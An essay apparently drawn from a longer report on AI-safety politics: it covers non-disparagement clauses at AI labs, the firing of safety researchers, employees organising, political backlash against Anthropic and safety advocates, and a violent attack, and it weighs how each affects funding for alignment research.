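In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they would lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. Anthropic had also used clauses against criticising the company, but said in a statement on *Habryka’s Shortform Feed* that its employees had never risked losing vested shares. It said it was removing the clauses from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

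Companies may still be pressuring departing staff not to criticise them. In October 2026 *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. 不懂经's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, mentions that companies may make departing staff choose between their vested shares and their freedom to criticise. It doesn't make clear which company did this or when, so it is weak evidence of a current policy. It also reports complaints that managers listened carefully and promised to change, then did nothing.

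OpenAI fired three safety researchers that same month after accusing them of leaking information about experiments with looped transformers, a type of model that may be harder to monitor, according to Astral Codex Ten. Alexander thinks the accusations were probably false and that OpenAI wanted to make an example of someone. He is in contact with people organising AI company employees, so he may have good information, but he presents one side of the dispute. OpenAI had also fired two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, including Leopold Aschenbrenner of its Superalignment team, who said he had angered managers by raising security concerns.

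The three dismissals are poor evidence that outside campaigns harm alignment work, even if Alexander is right about them, because the company was reacting to a leak. They do show that safety researchers can lose their jobs without quitting in protest. OpenAI's Superalignment team had also been short of computing power before its leaders left and criticised the company.

After the criticism of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators. Astral Codex Ten still suggested that employees demand a deadline for hiring them, so the promise may not mean much yet. Companies can also punish outside critics. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, and said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was behind the groups.

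Staying inside doesn't guarantee influence either. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He appealed to senior colleagues, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, but Google signed anyway. Wiblin gives a reason to doubt that even the most safety-minded company can be left to carry out Plan C. He reports that Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal law that would require the government to get a court's approval before halting a dangerous training run. Each halt order would expire after 45 days, and states could no longer halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

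Alexander suggests that employees stay and organise. American labour law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. The law might not cover a strike purely about extinction, but he thinks a company would hesitate to fire a dozen researchers it couldn't replace. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could also agree with each other to refuse to build a particularly dangerous kind of model. Governments watch for breaches of competition law more closely in deals between companies than in an agreement between staff, although Alexander admits that this one might be close to the legal limit.

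Such a group would put pressure on developers without removing their alignment researchers, and its members could still threaten to quit. But Alexander expects their bargaining power to be short-lived, because AI could start to replace AI researchers as soon as 2027.

### Political backlash

Opposition can also harm alignment research by turning politicians against everyone connected with AI safety, but avoiding pause campaigns does not protect a developer from political attacks. Anthropic was not campaigning to stop AI development, yet the Trump administration was hostile to it well before the resignations. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. In February 2026, after Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the defence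 secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism and declared it a risk to the military's supply chain.

When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk. People who worry about AI do coordinate to some extent. They write open letters together and share funders, and Astral Codex Ten recommends Psst, a nonprofit that gives employees legal advice and can help them resign in a way that gets noticed. This is ordinary campaigning, and many of the participants disagree bitterly, as the argument about SURA shows. But opponents can more easily dismiss resignations that look organised.

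Confusion about what campaigners want makes this worse. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing that America and China pause together, and an opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses. Campaigners who do want America to stop alone make that misunderstanding more likely. This supports Alexander's claim that SURA could reduce the chance of a global pause.

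Violence is another danger. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Alexander had warned in 2022 that violence would lose the movement all its support. Voters still backed restrictions on data centres in November, so this attack did not have that effect, but another could make companies less willing to let critics near their staff and models.

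However, AI safety has not become one party's cause. ChinaTalk discusses how Bernie Sanders, the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson and the podcaster Joe Rogan ended up on the same side. The writer Jasmine Sun says the more technocratic safety advocates had hesitated to talk to Sanders or Carlson, partly because they were unsure whether a mass movement would be destructive. Broad support makes it harder for one party to turn its voters against AI safety. But people who oppose AI because of jobs or electricity bills may not care about protecting alignment research.

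Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a more general warning in 2024. He argued that the AI safety community tends to seek power, even when its members mean well, and that societies defend themselves against groups that do this. The criticism clearly applies to campaigns for a pause, since a pause would require somebody to control who may train advanced AI. But Ngo's examples also included raising money, recruiting students and gaining influence inside companies, which supporters of alignment research do too. He recommended that the community pay more attention to whether outsiders see its actions as legitimate.

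Funding alignment research therefore avoids only some of the hostility. Grants don't threaten any company's sales, and the White House that attacked Anthropic had called for alignment funding in July 2025. But opponents can still attack the people who give and receive the money. Sun recalls that many people on the left distrusted safety advocates because they saw them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies, and suspected that talk of AI risk was marketing. Critics on the right have attacked effective altruism, the movement behind Coefficient Giving, which funds policy work as well as alignment research.

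Government-funded research is probably the least exposed, particularly when officials describe it as making AI reliable or secure. A private donor can reduce the risk by funding researchers with no ties to campaigns and letting them publish results that embarrass either side. But if politicians come to see all AI safety work as one movement, even those researchers may lose public money because of the campaigns.
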